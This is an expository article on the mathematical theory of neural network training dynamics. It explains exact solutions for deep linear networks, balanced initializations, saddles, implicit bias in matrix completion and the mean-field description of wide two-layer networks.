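# Why deep nonlinear networks resist the analysis that works for deep linear and wide two-layer networks

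## What it means to solve the training of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the function does something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph. Engineers can train a network without being able to predict how training will go. Solving the training of a network means deriving, from the network's design and the data, what the network will compute at each moment, where training will stop, and how long it will take to get there. Theorists can do this for networks with many layers if they leave out the activation functions, which are the nonlinear functions that let a network represent more than straight-line relationships. They can also closely describe the training of very wide networks with a single hidden layer. Nearly all networks in practical use have both many layers and activation functions,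 and there is no general method for solving their training.

### One neuron

Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a textbook, build networks out of neurons. A neuron takes a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the results together with a constant b (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function σ, the activation function:

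output = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Two common choices of σ are ReLU, which returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Neurons that receive the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between the data and the final output are called hidden layers. A shallow network has one hidden layer and a deep network has several. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, though people often call them all "weights".

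Training needs examples, each an input x with its right answer y, and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Theorists mostly use the average squared error. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its slope, recomputes the slopes and repeats. As the step size shrinks towards zero, gradient descent approaches a continuous motion called gradient flow, in which each parameter changes at a rate equal to minus its slope. Exact analyses usually work with gradient flow because a differential equation is easier to handle than a long sequence of small steps.

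*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides the set-up of training into architecture, data, task and learning rule. Researchers can inspect all four, and the paper points out that they can also record every weight, activation and gradient during training. It identifies complexity as the obstacle, because the equations of motion, though easy to write down, couple a huge number of variables nonlinearly.

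For a single neuron with one input, no bias and no activation function, they are easy. The output is wx. Suppose the right answer is always Sx, for some fixed number S, and write E[·] for an average over the data. Gradient flow on half the average squared error gives

dw/dt = −E[x²](w − S)

and, if w starts at zero, the solution is w(t) = S(1 − e^(−E[x²]t)), an exponential approach to the target that Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use as their baseline. With E[x²] = 1 the weight covers half the distance by time 0.69, whatever S may be.

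Now put the activation function back, so that the output is σ(wx). The equation becomes

dw/dt = E[(y − σ(wx)) σ′(wx) x]

where σ′ is the slope of σ. The linear neuron needed only two facts about the data, the averages E[x²] and E[xy], and one could compute both before training began. Here w sits inside σ, inside the average, so each new value of w calls for a new average over the whole data set. With one weight this is a nuisance, and a computer can tabulate the answer. With a million weights that all affect one another, tabulating is hopeless.

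### Many settings of the weights, one function

Much of the theory depends on distinguishing a network's weights from the function they compute. The parametrization map takes each choice of weights to its function, and many choices give the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the ways this happens. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged. So does doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it, or flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh neuron.

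Without activation functions, many more weight settings compute the same function. Replacing the weight matrices W₂ and W₁ with W₂g⁻¹ and gW₁, for any invertible matrix g, leaves their product W₂W₁ unchanged. For a hidden layer of 100 neurons, these equivalent settings form a 10,000-dimensional family. With ReLU, the family has only 100 dimensions, one for rescaling each neuron. With tanh, only a finite set of sign flips and swaps of neurons remains.

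Spare neurons add more ways to change the weights without changing the function, whatever the activation. One can split a neuron into two identical copies and share its outgoing weight between them in any proportion, or add a pair of identical neurons whose outgoing weights cancel. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, call a setting of the weights overparametrized when such changes can lead to a narrower network that computes the same function. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) uses nearly the same definition, more width than a given function requires, and distinguishes it from the other common meaning, more parameters than training examples. The two conditions often occur together in practice.

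As a result, the best settings of the weights in a highly overparametrized network typically form connected sets rather than isolated points, as Huang and Deng (2026) explain in their review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. Asking where training ends therefore means asking both which function the network learns and which point in the set it reaches. The point it reaches matters to anyone who looks inside the network, because Theiss and colleagues found ReLU networks that compute exactly the same function while their hidden layers have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity between inputs.

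Redundancy also affects how the function moves during training, and here a very small example is enough. Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, take a network whose output is uvx, two weights in a row with no activation function. The network computes multiplication by z = uv, so the loss L depends on the weights only through z. Gradient flow moves u at speed −vL′(z) and v at speed −uL′(z), and the product rule then gives

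dz/dt = −(u² + v²) L′(z)

This is a problem because z does not determine u² + v². The settings (u, v) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both compute multiplication by 1, but the factor is 2 for the first and 100.01 for the second. Two networks that currently compute the same function can therefore change at rates that differ about fifty-fold.

What rescues the example is that u² − v² never changes. The two speeds above make u·du/dt equal to v·dv/dt, so the difference keeps its starting value, λ say, throughout training and for any data. Such a function of the weights is a conserved quantity. Since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v², the equation for z becomes

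dz/dt = −√(λ² + 4z²) L′(z)

and the individual weights have gone. This is a closed equation: an equation of motion for a few chosen quantities that contains only those quantities and fixed numbers, which come from the data or from the starting point. The whole history of u and v enters through the single constant λ.

This does not happen in general. Tao (2026), in *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, studied the matrix version, two weight matrices with a hidden layer wider than both the input and the output, and asked when a single closed equation for their product holds for every possible loss. If the starting weights are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, such an equation exists with probability zero, unless the network has a single input and a single output, in which case it exists with probability one. Outside that case, exact closure requires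 carefully chosen starting weights, even though these networks are linear. Tao's theorem does not rule out weaker results, such as an equation that holds approximately or only for one particular loss.

### Two places where nonlinearity enters

The output of the network uvx is linear in the input x but nonlinear in the weights u and v. If x is fixed, doubling both weights quadruples the output. Training changes the weights, so the nonlinear relationship between weights and output shapes the equations of motion.

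The reverse combination exists too. Take the neuron σ(wx), start it at w₀, and replace it by its tangent line at that point:

σ(w₀x) + xσ′(w₀x)(w − w₀)

This is a straight line as a function of w, though it can be as curved in x as σ allows. Applying the same step to all the weights of a network at once gives a linearised network. With squared error, training it is ordinary linear regression on a fixed set of curved features of the data. Those features matter only through their kernel, a function that takes two inputs and returns a measure of their similarity. The kernel of a linearised network is called the neural tangent kernel. Some very wide networks stay close to their linearisation throughout training, which is called the lazy regime.

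Setting biases aside, the two kinds of linearity give four classes of model, each with a small example:

| | Output linear in the data | Output nonlinear in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Output linear in the weights | Linear regression: wx | Linearised networks and kernel models: wg(x), with g fixed |
| Output nonlinear in the weights | Deep linear networks: uvx | Ordinary deep networks: uσ(vσ(wx)) |

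In the top row, gradient flow on squared error is a linear differential equation, and its solutions, like the single linear neuron's, are built from exponentials. In the right-hand cell, however, the features never change. Simon and colleagues note that linearised networks do not capture the feature learning of real networks, and that theories built on them often overestimate how many examples a real network needs.

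Deep linear networks can represent only what linear regression can, but *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) justifies studying them because their training is nonlinear and may show behaviour typical of nonlinear networks. The example uvx already shows such behaviour. If u and v start equal and small, z follows an S-shaped curve, with a long delay and then a quick rise, as Nam and colleagues show. For S = 1, E[x²] = 1 and a start at z = 0.001, z reaches half its target at about time 3.5, compared with 0.69 for the single weight. If both weights start at zero, neither changes.

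The bottom right cell of the table is hard because the nonlinear features themselves depend on weights in training. The table doesn't quite capture this, since a model can belong in that cell without having such features. Nam and colleagues also describe a model with output a₁b₁g₁(x) + a₂b₂g₂(x) + …, in which the functions gₖ are fixed and can be as nonlinear as one likes. In their setting, it splits into separate copies of the two-weight problem, each with its own S-shaped curve. They used it on a set of parity tasks, each of which asks whether a few particular bits of the input contain an odd or even number of ones. After calibration on the first task alone, the model's curves tracked a real two-layer ReLU network as it learned the others. However, the ReLU network had to find the parity functions that Nam and colleagues had supplied to their model by hand.

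Wide two-layer networks, which have two layers of weights and so one hidden layer, do face that difficulty. They are nonlinear in both senses and their features can change. Theorists describe them through the mean-field limit, which follows the population of neurons instead of each neuron. But their hidden neurons take the raw data as input, which stays fixed during training, whereas the second hidden layer of a deeper network takes the outputs of the first, which change. The mean-field limit also leaves questions open about networks with one hidden layer at ordinary widths. *When Both Layers Learn*, a paper from June 2026, analyses a one-hidden-layer ReLU network as it learns to imitate a linear function, which is nearly the simplest possible target, and its introduction describes the training dynamics of such nonlinear models as not well understood.

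### What a solution should deliver

The linear neuron sets the standard for solving a network's training. Its training obeys a closed equation, and we can predict both its limit, w = S, and how fast it approaches that limit. The predicted curve should also match what happens when the neuron is trained on a computer. A simplified model meant to explain a larger network faces a harder test, because its predictions must hold for the larger network too.

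A result can meet some of these requirements without meeting others. A theorem may guarantee that the loss falls to zero without establishing which of the many zero-loss functions training reaches or how long it takes. A closed equation can be useful even if it has no explicit solution, because a computer needs far less computation to track a handful of quantities than a billion weights. Most theorists don't seek a formula for every weight. Simon and colleagues say that the work they survey mainly seeks coarse aggregate statistics.

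The same paper sets out seven aims for a theory of deep learning: it should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. A closed equation for the output alone would not be comprehensive, because the theory must also describe the hidden representations and the final weights, which the output only partly determines. A humble theory states explicitly where it stops working, which is a fair requirement for results that depend on special starting weights or infinite width.

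By these standards the bottom right cell is mostly empty once there is more than one hidden layer. Simon and colleagues (April 2026) end with ten open directions, ordered loosely by their paper's argument rather than by importance. The first is "What are simple, solvable models of genuinely deep, nonlinear learning?" They count a few special cases as solved but find no unified framework. They give scientific, practical and safety reasons for wanting one: the principles behind artificial networks may also shed light on biological intelligence, theory could replace much of the trial and error in designing and tuning models, and it is difficult to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

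*How are linear representations learned?* (July 2026) completely solves the training of a linear network and extends part of the theory to nonlinear networks, but it lists the difficulty of applying the theory to deep nonlinear ones among its key limitations.

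## How deep linear networks are solved

A deep linear network with weight matrices W₁, …, Wₙ outputs Wₙ⋯W₂W₁x, so the function it computes depends only on the end-to-end matrix W = Wₙ⋯W₁. Solving the training dynamics means finding a closed equation for how W changes during training, then splitting it into separate equations for single numbers. Both steps are exact only for special starting weights, but they are nearly exact for small random ones.

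### From many matrices to one equation

Menon (2024), in *The Geometry of the Deep Linear Network*, sets out the derivation, which goes back to Arora, Cohen and Hazan and needs little more than the product rule. Let L be a loss that depends on the weights only through W, and write L′(W) for the matrix of its slopes with respect to the entries of W. By the chain rule, gradient flow moves the pth weight matrix according to

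dWₚ/dt = −(Wₙ⋯Wₚ₊₁)ᵀ L′(W) (Wₚ₋₁⋯W₁)ᵀ

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The same slopes L′(W) drive every matrix, but the other matrices in the network multiply them on either side.

Now multiply the equation for Wₚ on the right by Wₚᵀ, and the equation for Wₚ₊₁ on the left by Wₚ₊₁ᵀ. The results agree:

(dWₚ/dt)Wₚᵀ = Wₚ₊₁ᵀ(dWₚ₊₁/dt) = −(Wₙ⋯Wₚ₊₁)ᵀ L′(W) (Wₚ⋯W₁)ᵀ

Adding each expression to its own transpose gives the rate of change of WₚWₚᵀ on the left and of Wₚ₊₁ᵀWₚ₊₁ in the middle. Since the two rates are equal, the difference

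Gₚ = Wₚ₊₁ᵀWₚ₊₁ − WₚWₚᵀ

keeps its starting value throughout training, for any data and any loss of this kind. It is the matrix version of u² − v² in the two-weight network.

Because each Gₚ is symmetric, a hidden layer of d neurons supplies at most d(d+1)/2 conserved numbers (Wendin and Altafini, 2025, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, a survey). For 100 neurons, that is 5,050 conserved numbers, while the weight settings that compute the same function form a 10,000-dimensional family. The other 4,950 dimensions are rotations of the hidden layer. Rotating the layer at the start rotates it in the same way at every later time and leaves W unchanged, so these dimensions don't interfere with solving for W. If the network uses ReLU, only the diagonal entries of Gₚ stay constant.

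The next step is the equation for W itself. With two matrices, the product rule gives

dW/dt = −W₂W₂ᵀ L′(W) − L′(W) W₁ᵀW₁

This isn't closed, since many different pairs W₁ and W₂ have the same product. Suppose, however, that the starting weights are balanced, meaning that every Gₚ is zero. Then W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂ for the whole of training, and so

WWᵀ = W₂(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₂ᵀ = W₂(W₂ᵀW₂)W₂ᵀ = (W₂W₂ᵀ)²

The unknown factor W₂W₂ᵀ is therefore the square root of WWᵀ, and by the same argument W₁ᵀW₁ is the square root of WᵀW. Substituting both gives a closed equation:

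dW/dt = −(WWᵀ)^½ L′(W) − L′(W)(WᵀW)^½

For n matrices there are n terms instead of two. The kth term is −(WWᵀ)^((n−k)/n) L′(W) (WᵀW)^((k−1)/n), where taking a fractional power of a symmetric matrix means raising each of its eigenvalues to that power.

### How close real starting weights come to balance

Weights drawn at random are never exactly balanced. But if they are small, the entries of Gₚ are even smaller, because they involve squares of weights, and they stay that small as the weights grow. For example, suppose the two-weight network uvx has target 1 and starts at u = 0.04 and v = 0.02. One weight is twice the other, but u² − v² is only 0.0012. It is still 0.0012 when uv reaches 1, where u ≈ 1.0003 and v ≈ 0.9997. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* that gradient flow from small initial weights brings the norms of the layers'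 weights close to equal, in ReLU networks as well as linear ones.

Weight decay, which adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights to the loss, also favours balance. Lindsey and Menon (2025), in *Regularization implies balancedness in the Deep Linear Network*, proved that among all weight settings with a given invertible end-to-end matrix, the balanced ones have the smallest sum of squares. They also found that when the weights follow the negative gradient of half the sum of squares while W stays fixed, every Gₚ shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t). In ordinary training with a penalty of γ/2 times the sum of squares, the same algebra gives a factor of e^(−2γt), so the weights still approach balance, but slowly if γ is small.

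### One component at a time

A closed matrix equation can still be hard to solve because the matrix entries affect one another. Saxe and co-authors found conditions under which they separate. The loss is half the average squared error, and the inputs are whitened, meaning they are rescaled and rotated so that the average of xxᵀ is the identity matrix. Then L′(W) = W − C, where C is the average of yxᵀ, and its entries measure how strongly each output correlates with each input.

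Every matrix is a sum of components. Each component picks out one input direction, multiplies by a strength called a singular value, and sends the result along one output direction. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. Saxe and co-authors also assumed an aligned start, in which the components of W have the same directions as those of C. Gradient flow then leaves the directions alone, and only the strengths change. If z is the strength of one component of W and s is the strength of the matching component of C,

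dz/dt = n z^(2−2/n) (s − z)

Menon and Yu (2025), in *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, state the factor n z^(2−2/n) in their diagonalisation of the closed equation. With n = 1 it equals 1, and the equation is the linear neuron's. With n = 2 the equation becomes

dz/dt = 2z(s − z)

which is also what the two-weight network uvx obeys from a balanced start with z positive. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

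z(t) = s / (1 + (s/z₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

A component of strength s that starts at z₀ reaches half its target at time ln(s/z₀ − 1)/(2s). With z₀ = 0.001, this time is 1.33 for s = 3, 3.45 for s = 1 and 23 for s = 0.1. When the component of strength 3 is half learned, the component of strength 1 has reached only 1.4% of its target. A single weight matrix learns all its components at the same pace, so the strongest components are learned first only because the network has more than one matrix.

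Extra matrices make the early plateau longer. The following half-way times are for a component with target s = 1:

| Number of weight matrices | Start at z = 0.001 | Start at z = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 3.45 | 6.91 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 99 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 500 |

With two matrices, a small z grows exponentially, so making the initial z a thousand times smaller only doubles the wait. With n ≥ 3 matrices, the relative growth rate is lower when z is smaller, and the wait is roughly z₀^(−(1−2/n)) / ((n − 2)s). The components are also learned at more distinct times. With three matrices, when the component of strength 3 is half learned, the component of strength 1 has reached only 0.3% of its target.

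The plateau lengthens with depth only if the individual weights start small. If a hundred balanced weights have a product of 0.001, each starts at about 0.93, and the half-way time falls back to about 9. In practice, one usually fixes the initial scale of each weight, so each extra layer of small weights makes the product smaller and the plateau longer.

In practice, the initial weights are not aligned with the data either. But while the weights are small, they grow fastest along the strongest component of C, which pulls the network's directions towards that component's. Wendin and Altafini describe the typical result, in which the loss stays nearly level for long stretches and drops sharply each time the network learns a new component. If training starts far from zero, it converges faster and the network learns the components together, which for wide enough networks is the lazy regime.

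### Plateaus and saddles

The plateaus correspond to saddles in the loss, which are points where all the slopes vanish but some route leads downhill. In 1989 Baldi and Hornik proved that, for a linear network with one hidden layer and squared loss, every local minimum is a global minimum and every other point where the slopes vanish is a saddle. Kawaguchi extended this to any number of layers in 2016.

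For whitened data and hidden layers at least as wide as the output, each saddle corresponds to a set of components that the network has learned while the others remain at zero. The loss at a saddle is half the sum of the squared strengths of the unlearned components, plus any error that no linear function could remove. For two components with strengths 3 and 1, the loss without that error is 5 when the network has learned neither, 4.5 when it has learned only the weak one, 0.5 when it has learned only the strong one, and 0 when it has learned both. Training from small initial weights passes close to the saddles at 5 and 0.5 as the loss falls.

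Saddles differ in how hard they are to leave. Near zero, the loss of the two-weight network is approximately

½s² − s·uv

so moving along u = v lowers it in proportion to the square of the distance. Wendin and Altafini call such a saddle strict. With three weights the loss is approximately ½s² − s·u₁u₂u₃. All its second derivatives vanish at zero, and it falls only with the cube of the distance. This makes the saddle degenerate, or non-strict, and networks with two or more hidden layers have such saddles. Theorems guarantee that gradient methods almost always avoid strict saddles, but the guarantee need not hold for degenerate ones, and Wendin and Altafini warn that training can slow so much near them that it stops too early. The jump in the table between two matrices and three reflects the same change.

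Weight decay can turn the degenerate saddle at zero into a bad local minimum, as Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) found in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*. In the three-weight example, a penalty of (γ/2)(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²) rises with the square of the distance from zero, whereas the fit improves only with the cube. Close enough to zero, the penalty therefore outweighs the improvement in fit, however small γ is. With two weights both effects are quadratic, and zero is a minimum only if γ is at least s. The theorem about bad local minima therefore does not generally hold when a penalty is added to the squared loss.

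The theorem also doesn't guarantee that every run succeeds, because perfect balance can itself prevent success. If u = −v at the start, then z = uv is negative. For a positive target, z then rises towards zero and stops there, because the weights stay opposite and both shrink towards zero. If u² ≠ v² at the start, z passes through zero and reaches the target. The failing starts lie on a single line in the plane of u and v, so a random draw will miss them, but they are a reminder that the closed equation describes only special trajectories.

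### Menon's geometric account

Menon interprets these results geometrically, in the space of weights. For the two-weight network, that space is a plane. The points with u² − v² = λ form a hyperbola, and gradient flow never leaves it, whatever the data. The points with uv = z form another hyperbola and all give the same function. The two families cross at right angles, so training moves along a curve in the first family and across curves in the second. For matrices, the curves become higher-dimensional surfaces, called invariant manifolds where they are smooth. Two 2×2 matrices have eight weights, and balance imposes three conditions, which leaves a five-dimensional manifold. Four of its dimensions describe W, and the fifth is a rotation of the hidden layer.

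The closed equation for W has a geometric meaning too. Gradient flow takes the steepest way down, and which way is steepest depends on how one measures distance. Bah, Rauhut and colleagues showed that the closed equation is gradient flow on the loss in terms of W alone, provided that one measures changes in W with a particular metric, a rule that assigns a length to each small change. For a single component, the rule gives a change dz the length

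dz / √(n z^(2−2/n))

With two weights, this length is dz/√(2z). The same change in z has a greater length when z is close to zero, so training is slow there.

Menon and Yu explained where the metric comes from. The length of a change in W is the ordinary Euclidean length of the shortest movement of the weights along the balanced manifold that produces it. With two weights, for example, integrating dz/√(2z) from z = 0 to z = 1 gives √2, which is the distance in the plane from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

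They also measured how many balanced settings of the weights compute a given W. The settings form a set with a finite volume, and the logarithm of that volume is an entropy, by analogy with physics, where entropy counts the microscopic arrangements behind one observable state. If W is invertible and has singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, the formula is

S(W) = constant + ½ Σ log[(σᵢ² − σⱼ²) / (σᵢ^(2/n) − σⱼ^(2/n))]

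where the sum runs over all pairs i < j. For two 2×2 matrices it reduces to a constant plus ½ log(σ₁ + σ₂). Here the set consists of circles, one for each way of orienting the hidden layer, and turning the hidden layer traces out a longer circle when the singular values are larger.

Entropy would matter if training were slightly noisy. A small step along the tangent to a circle always lands just outside it, so random steps in either direction add up to a steady outward drift. Similarly, noise that only moves the weights between equivalent settings can push W itself towards higher entropy. Menon conjectured that such noise, from sources such as rounding errors, determines which of the many functions that fit the data training finds. He also suggested that entropy might be the origin of implicit regularization, the tendency of training to favour simple solutions without being instructed to.

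In *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network*, Chen, Kotwal and Menon (2025) tested the conjecture that entropy explains why experiments tend to produce low-rank solutions (those with few nonzero singular values). They studied a case they could solve exactly, in which the loss is a symmetric and suitably convex function of the singular values alone. They minimised the loss minus 1/β times the entropy, where a larger β means less noise, and proved that all the singular values are equal at the minimum. For example, with a loss of ½(σ₁² + σ₂²), two 2×2 matrices and β = 1, both singular values are 0.5. In this case entropy favours matrices that use every direction equally, which is the opposite of low rank. Fitting real data rarely gives such a symmetric loss, as they acknowledge, so the result does not refute the conjecture, but the only case solved in full does not support it.

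### Which starting weights give a closed equation

All of this geometry rests on balanced weights, and Menon finds it somewhat mysterious that they matter so much in practice, since a random start has zero chance of being balanced. Marcotte and colleagues define a wider class of starts, the relaxed balanced initializations, and prove that these give a closed equation for W at any depth. In the two-matrix case, the conserved difference G = W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ may be a multiple of the identity matrix instead of zero. For certain shapes of two-matrix network, they show that no other start has a closely related property, in which the equation must hold for all weights with the same conserved quantities.

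Tao went further for two matrices of full rank with a hidden layer wider than both the input and the output. His classification lists every start from which one closed equation serves all losses. In one group, G equals λ times the identity once one discards the hidden directions that the weights don't use. In the other, G has one positive eigenvalue a, repeated once for each output, and one negative eigenvalue −b, repeated once for each input, and its remaining eigenvalues are zero. The resulting equation has the same form in both groups:

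dW/dt = −(c²I + WWᵀ)^½ L′(W) − L′(W)(c²I + WᵀW)^½

with c = |λ|/2 or c = (a + b)/2. Setting c = 0 recovers the balanced equation, and for single numbers it is the equation for uv from the previous section. That equation covered every start because a single number G is always a multiple of 1. Once there is more than one input or output, G has to satisfy several exact equalities, which is why random starts fail.

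Random starts can come close, however, if one draws all the weights independently, with variance inversely proportional to the width of the hidden layer, and makes that layer very wide. By the law of large numbers, the rows of W₂ are then nearly perpendicular and equally long, as are the columns of W₁, and the product W₂W₁ is nearly zero. The eigenvalues of G are therefore all close to a, −b or zero, the values that Tao's second group requires, and his theorem allows for an approximate equation of this kind. For squared loss and two matrices, Marcotte and colleagues cite several exact formulas for W(t) that hold under other specific conditions.

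Less is known about networks with three or more matrices. Marcotte and colleagues prove that relaxed balanced initializations give a closed equation, but they obtain its metric explicitly only in the limit of infinitely many layers.

### Which minimum training reaches

When the data leave W partly undetermined, we may not be able to tell where training ends, even with a closed equation. This is hardly an issue in the whitened problem with plenty of data, because there is only one best W.

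The standard example is matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix when only some of its entries are known. A shop does this when it predicts which products a customer would like from the few the customer has rated. Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2019) reported theory and experiments in which adding layers strengthened the tendency towards low-rank completions, which often recovered the missing entries more accurately. In *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion*, Cohen, Menon and Veraszto (2022) gave networks only the diagonal of a 20×20 matrix. Completions of any rank from 1 to 20 could fit those entries, yet even networks of three matrices tended strongly towards low rank.

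Menon reduced the puzzle to its smallest case, a 2×2 matrix whose diagonal entries are known to be 1, so any off-diagonal values fit perfectly. The completion has rank one only if the two unknown entries multiply to 1. Simulations from random starts approach rank-one completions and cluster around the matrix in which every entry is 1. In 2024 he asked for a proof that this happens for suitable balanced starts, and asked whether other starts lead elsewhere. A year later Chen and colleagues wrote that the limit of W always exists but that no available method identifies it, even for matrices this small.

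Shin and Yun (2026), in *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, answered the question for one family of starts. Every weight matrix begins with α on the diagonal and α/m off it, with m greater than 1. In the 2×2 case the reason for their result fits in a few lines. By symmetry, all n weight matrices stay equal, and each has just two eigenvalues, p and q, which start at α(1 + 1/m) and α(1 − 1/m). The singular values of W are pⁿ and qⁿ. Because the data concern only the diagonal, the same error r = 1 − (pⁿ + qⁿ)/2 drives both:

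dp/dt = pⁿ⁻¹r, dq/dt = qⁿ⁻¹r

With two matrices, p and q grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays constant. For m = 10, the singular values of W end at 1.20 and 0.80 however small α is, so the completion is far from rank one. With three matrices, 1/q − 1/p stays constant instead, at about 0.2/α. If α is small, 1/q therefore stays large throughout, and q stays small. For m = 10, the singular values end at about 1.96 and 0.045 when α = 0.1, and at about 2.00 and 0.0001 when α = 0.01.

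Shin and Yun prove the general version, for larger matrices with known blocks along the diagonal. At any depth of three or more, the limit approaches rank one as α shrinks to zero. In the 2×2 problem, the limit still has full rank for any α above zero, though its smaller singular value may be negligible. But if each weight matrix starts as α times the identity, p and q stay equal throughout training, which ends at the identity matrix at every depth and for every α.

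They attribute this to coupling. In a product of two matrices, the top left entry of W depends on the first row of W₂ and the first column of W₁, while the bottom right entry depends on the second row and the second column. The two known entries share no weights, so they train independently. A third matrix in the middle contributes to every entry of W, so the known entries share weights and can affect each other's training. Sharing weights is not quite enough to couple them, however, because they still train independently from the exceptional start.

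Coupling also makes the outcome depend on the order in which data arrive. Shin and Yun first trained a two-matrix model on only the diagonal entries, starting from α times the identity, and then revealed one positive off-diagonal entry. A rank-one completion requires the remaining entry to be positive, but they proved that it becomes negative because the model already fits most of the data and moves only to the nearest solution. In experiments with random starts, deeper models largely avoided this problem because they had reached low-rank solutions before the new data arrived.

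So Menon's question has been answered for these symmetric starts but not for random ones. Shin and Yun's simulations with Gaussian weights follow the same pattern, but they describe the individual trajectories as almost impossible to analyse. Theorists can say more when all the weight matrices are diagonal, because each entry of the product then has its own weights. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), an overview, explains that gradient flow in this case favours sparse solutions, in which most entries are zero, if the measurements satisfy the null space property. Full matrices have directions as well as strengths, and when the data are incomplete, the directions can change while the strengths grow. Arora and colleagues' argument that depth widens the gap between strengths relied on directions that had already settled, which Shin and Yun point out was assumed rather than derived from the theory.

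## How wide two-layer networks are solved

A deep linear network can have a closed equation because its output depends only on the product of its weight matrices. A wide two-layer network has activation functions, so its weights can't be reduced to a product, but it can be simplified in another way because its output doesn't depend on the order of its neurons. If there are enough neurons, one can record only what fraction of them have each setting of the weights, much as a physicist describes a gas by its density instead of listing its molecules. Several groups independently derived the equation for this distribution in 2018.

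### From a list of neurons to a population

Let θ stand for all the weights of one hidden neuron: its incoming weights w, its bias b and its outgoing weight a. The neuron contributes φ(x; θ) = aσ(w·x + b), and the network averages the contributions of its N neurons:

f(x) = (1/N) Σ φ(x; θᵢ)

Since the neurons are exchangeable (swapping them doesn't change the output), the output depends only on the distribution ρ of their weights:

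f(x) = ∫ φ(x; θ) ρ(θ) dθ

At finite width N, ρ consists of N equal point masses. If the initial weights are drawn i.i.d., the initial ρ approaches the distribution they were drawn from as N grows, by the law of large numbers.

The factor 1/N makes each neuron's contribution so small that the output can change appreciably only if typical neurons move appreciably. With a factor of 1/√N instead, the neurons can together change the output by a fixed amount even if each moves by only about 1/√N, which leads to the lazy regime.

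Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, start by multiplying out the squared error. Half the average squared error is

L = ½E[y²] + (1/N) Σ V(θᵢ) + (1/2N²) Σ U(θᵢ, θⱼ)

with V(θ) = −E[y φ(x; θ)] and U(θ, θ′) = E[φ(x; θ) φ(x; θ′)]. V is low for a neuron whose contribution correlates with the right answer, and U is high for two neurons that contribute the same thing. Gradient descent thus pulls neurons towards useful weights and pushes apart neurons that do the same job.

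Under gradient flow, with every speed multiplied by N to offset the factor 1/N, each neuron obeys

dθᵢ/dt = −∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρ), where Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(θ′) dθ′

Ψ(θ; ρ) equals E[(f(x) − y) φ(x; θ)], the correlation between the network's current error and the contribution of a neuron at θ. The other neurons affect the velocity only through ρ, so any two neurons with the same weights move together. Counting the neurons that flow into and out of each small region then gives

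∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ(θ; ρ))

This is the mean-field equation. It is closed because its right-hand side contains only ρ and fixed averages over the data. Unlike the closed equation for a deep linear network, it doesn't require balanced weights, but its unknown is a distribution instead of a matrix.

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, point out that the population obeys this equation at every width, even with five neurons. Infinite width changes only the starting condition, from N randomly placed points to the distribution that produced them. They also derive an equation for the learned function:

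∂f(x)/∂t = −E[M(x, x′)(f(x′) − y(x′))]

The average is over x′, and M(x, x′) is the average of ∇φ(x; θ)·∇φ(x′; θ) over neurons. In the lazy regime M would be the fixed neural tangent kernel, but here it changes as the neurons move, so the equation for f isn't closed and we have to track ρ.

A smooth population can also have symmetries that no finite set of neurons has. Mei and colleagues used this to analyse a network learning to distinguish two clouds of points with the same centre but different spreads. Rotating the data leaves its distribution unchanged, so a population that starts out rotationally symmetric stays that way, and only the lengths of the weight vectors matter. In one experiment with 40-dimensional data, this reduced the equation from 40 dimensions to one, and its numerical solution closely matched histograms of the weight lengths in a network of 800 neurons.

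### Convex, but only if neurons could jump

The loss is not convex in the weights. Suppose the target function is tanh(x) and the network is a single neuron a·tanh(wx). The settings (a, w) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give zero loss, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input, so its loss is positive. If instead half of a population of neurons is at (1, 1) and half is at (−1, −1), their average output is tanh(x) and the loss is still zero.

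Averaging two populations averages their outputs, unlike averaging two weight settings. Since f is linear in ρ and the squared error is convex in f, the loss is convex in ρ. Mixing a small share of an optimal population into any other therefore lowers the loss, unless the loss is already minimal.

This doesn't settle the matter, because training can't mix populations. Mixing removes neurons from one place and creates them in another, whereas gradient flow moves each neuron along a continuous path. Mei and colleagues describe this as local conservation of mass. If the neurons stay in two separate clusters, the share in each cluster can't change, even if a different split would be better.

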